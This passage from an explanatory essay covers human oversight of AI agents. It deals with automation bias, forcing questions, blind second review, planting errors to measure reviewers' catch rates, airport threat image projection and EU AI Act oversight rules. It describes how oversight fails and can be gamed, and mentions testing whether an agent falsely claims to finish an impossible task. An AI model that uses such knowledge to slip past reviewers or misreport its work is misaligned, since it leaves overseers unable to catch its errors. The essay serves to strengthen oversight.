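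She has found both errors without suspecting anything. The boxes work because each has one correct answer, which she can find in a minute or two from a source other than the agent. Software can also compare her entries with the payment, but a ticked box marked "I have reviewed this" would give it nothing to compare.

The mismatch in the account number shows only that the account is new. Like the participants who gave up the right ingredient, she might decide that the agent has more recent information and accept 4471. The company should release the payment only after someone calls the sawmill on its old telephone number. Her entry is also not an independent check if she copied it from the agent's summary or if the agent can edit the supplier file.

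A fixed rule could compare the account numbers, so her time is better spent on facts that software can't reach, such as a paper delivery note. The company also has to know what to ask. If nobody had thought about short deliveries when designing the form, it would have had no box for the panels and she would have overpaid.

### Long reports and judgement calls

Judging first takes a lot of time when the agent delivers a long report. A reviewer would have to redo the analysis to reach her own conclusion about the farming cooperative's advisory service, and the company would lose all the time it had hoped to save by using the agent.

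She could judge parts of it instead. Before opening the report, she could write down what she means by productivity, roughly how large an effect she expects and which farms the analysis should cover. Then she could recalculate one figure chosen at random. She would probably notice if the report answered the wrong question, but she would miss most isolated errors in the figures.

What to count as productivity is a judgement call, so she can't look up the answer. She may also abandon her first answer once she sees the agent's. Analysts in the cooperative trial who had already expressed a preference often gave it up when the agent disagreed, whereas the radiologists rarely changed their diagnoses. The radiologists were working in their own field and saw only a mark and a confidence score, while the analysts were new to farming and their agent gave arguments for its answer.

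Recording the first answer is still useful because it preserves a disagreement that would otherwise disappear. The board could see that an analyst had chosen yield per hectare and then switched to yield per unit of cost after reading the agent's argument. It could then ask which measure suits the cooperative, but the record alone wouldn't show which analyst or argument to believe.

### Questions before approval

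An easier way to make someone think is to ask her a question about the agent's work. Before approving a payment, for example, the manager could be required to write down what evidence would make her reject it and where she would find it. For the sawmill, a good answer would be "the supplier tells us it hasn't changed banks", and she would then know to call the supplier.

The closest test with a language model is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). Its 214 participants reviewed AI-generated plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error: an inappropriate step in an analysis of product reviews, a missing step in a revision of meeting minutes, and irrelevant steps in a news summary. Participants judged whether the work was ready, answered the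 questions assigned to their group, and judged it again.

One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both and a fourth did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Ghosh and colleagues found that combining the questions may not help and could do harm. In separate interviews with 12 people, users thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that chose by asking its staff might pick the less effective one.

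The assumptions question suits the furniture maker's agent well, since the agent planned to match each invoice to its order and pay. A clerk who has to name an assumption behind that step has a fair chance of writing that the goods arrived, and she can then add the delivery records to the plan before the agent starts. The experiment didn't test this use, because participants saw each plan together with a finished draft. The draft also always followed the plan, which agents don't always do.

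The wording of the agent's message might help too. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people judged better when an AI presented its assessments as questions than when it gave causal explanations or no feedback. Instead of stating that "the bank details are up to date", the agent could ask "Has the sawmill confirmed account 4471?", which at least invites the manager to look for an answer.

### Arguments for more than one answer

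An agent can also present several options with the case for each, instead of one recommendation. Recchia and colleagues tested a version of this with 192 online participants, who answered difficult questions that each had two possible answers. The participants could talk freely with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers.

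Reading both arguments made participants more accurate on questions where the model was wrong, but it gave them no overall advantage. It also takes longer than reading one recommendation. In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's longer answers online, and one group also had the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. More effort evidently doesn't guarantee a better check, particularly when the search follows guidance from the model being checked.

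Alternatives are most useful for judgement calls and much less useful for questions of fact. The agent in the cooperative trial made the case for only one option. If the analyst had also read an equally good case for the other, she might have noticed that she had a choice to make. But an agent could write a reasonable argument for either of the sawmill's account numbers, and the manager would still have to phone to check which was right.

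### A second reviewer

Two people who look at the same screen may add little to each other's judgement. In Skitka's flight simulator, pairs of students made as many errors as students who flew alone. A parallel study also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, though it had no solo pilots for comparison. One possible reason is that people make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three, watching a screen for brief flashes, made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

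A blind second review avoids some of this, because the second reviewer doesn't know what the first one decided. Suppose the manager catches 40% of wrong payments and stops 10% of sound ones, as in the earlier example, and a colleague does equally well. If their mistakes are independent and either can stop a payment, together they catch 64% of wrong payments and stop 19% of sound ones. The reviews also take twice as much staff time.

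Two reviewers' mistakes won't be independent if both have seen the agent's answer. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start agreed more with one another than those who answered first (0.55 versus 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the extra agreement may have come from good advice, but two reviewers can also agree because both accepted the same wrong answer from the agent.

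The second reviewer should therefore not see the agent's proposal either. The company could give her the invoice and its own records, ask her to work out what it owes and to which account, and let software compare her answer with the payment. This would be sensible for a payment of €18,400 to a new account, but would waste her time on an order of sandpaper.

### Answering for accuracy

A company can also tell reviewers that they will be held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. This helped the students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's accountability experiment, but *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found no significant effect on professional pilots. Many pilots may already feel responsible for what they do, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. The same is probably true of a finance manager whose name is on the payments.

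The company has more influence over what the reviewer is held accountable for. If it measures how many payments she clears in an hour, it encourages quick approvals. If it blames her only for bad payments that got through, she can protect herself by rejecting anything unfamiliar, and the false alarm rate will rise. The company would have to count both the bad payments she approves and the good ones she rejects.

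The company also has to give the manager the means to judge accurately. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users bear almost all the burden of overseeing agents but have virtually none of the mechanisms they need. If a manager has ten seconds for each payment and no access to the delivery records, holding her accountable won't help her judge accurately and will only make her the person the company blames.

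### When people switch the checks off

All these designs slow people down, and people who find a check annoying may turn it off, as many Claude Code users have done with permission prompts. If a new design raises the catch rate from 40% to 50% but half the reviewers turn it off and check nothing, the overall catch rate falls to 25%.

The experiments give this worry some support. Radiologists who had to answer first were less willing to use the AI in their daily work (3.2 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale), though this difference could be due to chance. In the experiment with meals, people who enjoyed effortful thinking liked the forcing designs significantly less than immediate suggestions, while the others showed no clear preference. The people most likely to benefit might therefore be the first to switch the designs off.

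Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs in only a small fraction of cases, where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. Mitchell and colleagues also want friction at strategic points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends targeted over uniform friction, but cautions that the evidence comes from people reviewing single suggestions, not an agent's changes to many files after a long task. At the furniture maker, if the two boxes take two minutes to fill in, using them for all fourteen invoices takes 28 minutes a week, and using them only for the new bank account takes two.

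Targeting may lead the manager to assume that a payment without the boxes is safe and look at it less closely, as the mammogram readers did with images marked clear. Adding the boxes to one or two ordinary invoices a week, chosen at random, would make their absence less reassuring and give the company some chance of finding errors that its targeting rule misses. The rejected panels are one example. If the fraudster hadn't written that week, a rule about new bank accounts would never have led the manager to ask the warehouse about them.

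The company can also decide who can switch the checks off. A programmer working alone controls her own settings, but the company doesn't have to let a finance manager change the payment system's rules. She can still type whatever gets her past the form, so most boxes should ask for something that software can compare with a record. Written answers are easier to fake, and the company should require them only for decisions important enough that a colleague will read them.

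## Testing whether review works

If the furniture maker asked the manager to fill in the two boxes for a few ordinary invoices, she would sometimes find a real error, but the company still wouldn't know how many errors she misses. To work out her catch rate, it would need to know which of the payments she approved were wrong, and in ordinary work nobody knows that.

Her approval rate doesn't show whether her review works, just as the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts didn't. If 99% of payments are correct, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Someone who rejects one payment in a hundred at random also approves 99%, but catches only 1% of the wrong ones.

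Public bodies have the same problem. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for EU institutions, cites an outside audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about whether the officers used their own judgement, and it is right not to conclude more. The rate would be the same if Viogén was right in 95% of cases and the officers correctly overruled it in the rest.

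### How to plant an error

A company can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors in the work and counting how many the reviewer stops. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for agents. They would also test the agent itself by giving it an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it reports that it can't do it.

The company first has to choose realistic errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tests an AI reviewer on financial drafts, uses figures from the wrong period, figures from another company and numbers with two digits swapped. The furniture maker could copy errors it has run into before, such as a changed account number or a delivery 20 panels short.

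A company that tests its reviewers with only glaring errors will overestimate how well they catch mistakes, because reviewers catch large errors much more often than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts clearly disagreed with 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

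Some of the planted errors should be omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different things than AI systems do, but the finance manager also didn't notice that the agent's report left out the delivery record.

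The planted errors also have to be harmless. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, only the text on the screen changed. The furniture maker's payment software could likewise block a planted payment whatever the manager clicks. It should reveal the test as soon as she decides, or she may spend an hour warning the sawmill about a fraud that doesn't exist. Someone else has to keep a list of the planted errors and make sure none of them ends up in the accounts or the supplier file.

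The company should hide the planted errors among real work by using its normal suppliers and formats and choosing the timing at random. It also has to decide how many to plant. If it plants one a week among fourteen real invoices, at least one payment in 15 will be wrong, whereas the real rate might be one in 500. People catch more errors when errors are common, so the test would overstate how well the manager would do without planted errors. But if the company keeps planting them permanently, she may also catch more of the real ones.

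When scoring the test, the company should ask for the reason behind each rejection. If the manager stops a payment because the freight charge looks high, she hasn't noticed the false account number.

### What 17 out of 20 means

Suppose she catches 17 of 20 planted errors, or 85%. Luck could have raised or lowered that score, and a 95% interval shows by how much. If the company repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain her true catch rate. A common formula for the two ends of the interval, Wilson's, is

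(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *r* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *r* = 0.85 and *n* = 20, this is (0.946 ± 0.184) / 1.192, or about 64% to 95%. The simpler textbook formula gives 69% to 101%, which is impossible at the upper end.

| Caught | 95% interval | Time needed at one planted error a week |
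|---|---|---|
| **17 of 20** | 64% to 95% | about 5 months |
| **85 of 100** | 77% to 91% | about 2 years |
| **340 of 400** | 81% to 88% | nearly 8 years |

Twenty planted errors are too few to rank reviewers. If a colleague caught 13 of 20, the difference between the two reviewers could easily be due to chance. A test of this size can still reveal very poor review. A manager who caught only four would have an interval of 8% to 42%, so the company could be fairly sure that she was missing most errors.

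A company with many reviewers can learn how well the group performs much faster by combining their results. Anthropic showed each tester only one dangerous command, which is almost no evidence about any individual, but the 1,053 results together gave a fairly precise average.

The confidence interval accounts only for chance. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overestimate the share of real errors that reviewers catch, and planting more errors will narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

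### Threats planted in airport baggage

The idea of planting errors is much older than AI agents. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now use a version called threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the security officer reports a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals whether the image was planted. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that many countries require airports to use the method.

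The best evidence that threat image projection measures something real comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The system aimed to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their baggage, and screeners found the item in 79% of these 1,184 covert tests.

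Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests. A planted-image score one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between screeners) was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of passing, for example a chance of about 85% rather than 79% of finding a real item. Planted images therefore help to identify stronger and weaker screeners, but the scores overstate how good screeners are, since they detected a higher share of planted images than of real items.

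Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, examined why planted threats might be easier to detect. In their study, 83 screeners viewed images from an airport's system. Screeners more often detected threats that looked artificial because they lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, but this raised the airport's overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. The contents of the baggage mattered more. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, and when the researchers left out images of baggage with little in it, the detection rate was about ten points lower.

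Buser and colleagues also worked out how many planted images an airport needs to compare screeners. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, and this took an average of 214 images. A furniture maker that plants one error a week would need about four years to plant that many. The number may be different for invoices because it depends on how much reviewers differ. Still, a company shouldn't discipline anyone over a test with 20 planted errors.

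The EDPS recommends threat image projection as a model for overseeing automated decisions and says it prevents complacency. The evidence that it prevents complacency is weaker than the evidence that it measures performance. Detection rates at the airport rose over the four years, but screeners may have become familiar with the stored images.

A test also helps only if someone looks at the results. In 2016, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that some airports hadn't sent their threat image results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software, so the agency responsible for airport security could make only limited use of them to improve training.

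### Counting false alarms

The company can't tell from catch rates alone how often reviewers stop sound payments. Suppose two reviewers both catch 85% of errors, but one wrongly stops 2% of sound payments and the other 40%. Among 500 payments with one real error, the first would wrongly stop about 10 and the second about 200.

False alarms are usually easier to count than missed errors, because someone looks into a rejected payment anyway. If the supplier confirms the account and the goods arrived, the rejection was a false alarm. The company has to separate false alarms from payments that the manager stopped for another good reason, such as a missing signature. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false alarm rate because the airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags without a planted image, and screeners had rejected many of those for breaking other rules, such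 as the limit on liquids.

The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors and had a false alarm rate of 10%. The gap between the two rates shows that they could partly tell good ratings from bad ones. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that caught 71 errors might also have flagged hundreds of sound passages.

### Weaker signs of poor review

Companies can also look for signs of careless review in their existing records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, or spend no more time on complicated work than on simple work. If the manager approved the sawmill's payment after four seconds, she can't have compared it with the supplier file. A long review is much weaker evidence that she did, because she might have been on the phone.

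Like Singapore's framework, Mitchell and colleagues recommend tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent, but a falling rate may mean only that the agent has improved.

They also propose tracking whether a reviewer asks for more evidence when the stakes rise. This seems the most useful of the three signs because it is closest to verification. If the manager opened the supplier file for the sawmill but not for the sandpaper, she was probably paying attention. But a log can show only that she opened the file, not that she compared the numbers.

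In an audit, someone else re-examines a sample of the payments that the manager approved. Audits can find errors that nobody thought to plant, but they need large samples. If one payment in 500 is wrong and she catches 40% of the errors, an audit of 500 approved payments would find, on average, 0.6 errors that she missed. At fourteen invoices a week, 500 payments is more than eight months of work. The EDPS suggests examining more of the high-risk cases, and warns that an audit comes after a decision has taken effect.

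Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use data collected for safety to judge people's performance. Reviewers can also get around the monitoring. The manager can wait twenty seconds before clicking if the company questions every faster approval, and she can reject a few small payments if it expects her to reject 3% of all payments.

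Planted errors are harder to game, but people can learn to recognise them. If every planted error involves a bank account, the manager will learn to check bank accounts and ignore deliveries. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy planted images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. The airport they studied replaced at least a tenth of its planted images every year.

They also describe a more dangerous side effect. A screener who only ever sees planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image. The finance manager could make the same mistake if she rejects a payment, learns from the software that it isn't a test, and then approves it because she thinks she was wrong to worry. The message should therefore say that the payment is real and that her concern still needs an answer.

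Covert tests reduce this problem and cover more of the process than planted images do. The furniture maker could send its own agent an email from a fake supplier with a new account number, and have the bank block that account. This would test both whether the agent questions the email and whether the manager questions the payment.

How managers use the results affects whether staff cooperate. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Leigh Coney, a consultant who advises companies to plant errors occasionally and share the results anonymously with the whole team. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after each check, since high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. These ideas are sensible, but the article gives no evidence that they work.

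### What to do about a poor result

The company should first find out which errors the manager missed and what she could see at the time. She may not have had enough time or access to records. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. If several reviewers miss the same error, the display is a more likely cause than the reviewers.

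If she misses errors mainly late in a session, breaks might help. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis from Basel, the EU lets screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload became worse at detecting planted images after ten minutes. Reading invoices is different work, so the company should check its own results before setting a limit.

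Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Rotation gives the manager a rest from reviewing, but a replacement who doesn't know the suppliers may miss things she would have caught.

If the manager misses errors even when she is fresh and has the records open, she may be out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. She could process a few invoices by hand each month, which would also show the company whether her accuracy is falling. Mitchell and colleagues don't report a trial of any of these measures with agents, so the company should plant errors again afterwards. If she caught 8 of 20 planted errors before and 17 of 20 after, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

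### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must enable those people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

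Being aware of a bias doesn't stop people from having it. Skitka's students kept following wrong instructions even when told to verify every one. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require anyone to measure that share.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which is identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule may not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the most likely uses of the technology, if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Under the Act's preamble, it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. A log would show that two people confirmed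 the match, but they might both have looked at the same match score and accepted it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and left the oversight duties themselves unchanged. The new date covers remote biometric identification. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, also gives August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes mostly gave the EU more time.

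An agent that only pays a furniture maker's suppliers would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't cover it even then. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk.

The EDPS paper sets a more demanding standard, though it doesn't interpret the law. It calls human oversight effective only if the oversight tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. It also rejects the assumption that a decision isn't automated if a person makes the final choice. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it says, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. The paper recommends regular outside audits of how much reviewers depend on the system, and second reviews, which can be blind.

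### Does requiring a human make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examines 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising systems a government might otherwise have had to reject. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off each decision, and can blame that official if someone is harmed.

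The evidence on automation bias strongly supports the first part of this argument. The second part depends on what would happen without the rule. If an agency would have used the same algorithm with nobody checking it, even a reviewer who catches 14% of its mistakes prevents some harm. But if the promise of human review persuaded lawmakers to allow the algorithm, that reviewer has helped to cause the 86% of mistakes that they miss.

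One response is to require evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it. Under a similar proposal by Green, agencies would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and the public would have to review and approve their case before they could use the algorithm. The EDPS describes a related proposal by Johann Laux, under which organisations would publish the results of tests of their human oversight and disclose whether it is genuine or symbolic.

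Planted errors could supply much of the proof that review works. An agency could publish the share of planted errors its reviewers caught, with an uncertainty interval, along with their false alarm rate and a description of the errors. Someone outside the agency should choose the errors, since the agency would have a reason to pick easy ones. A regulator would also need the power to stop the agency from using the system after a bad result, because otherwise the agency could publish a catch rate of 14% and keep using it.

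Planting errors can't fully prove that review works for decisions that have no agreed right answer. An agency can put a wrong date of birth in a benefits claim and see whether an official notices, but it has no agreed wrong answer to plant when the question is how much risk justifies keeping someone in custody. Even if officials caught every planted error, that wouldn't settle Green's other question of whether the government should be using the algorithm at all.
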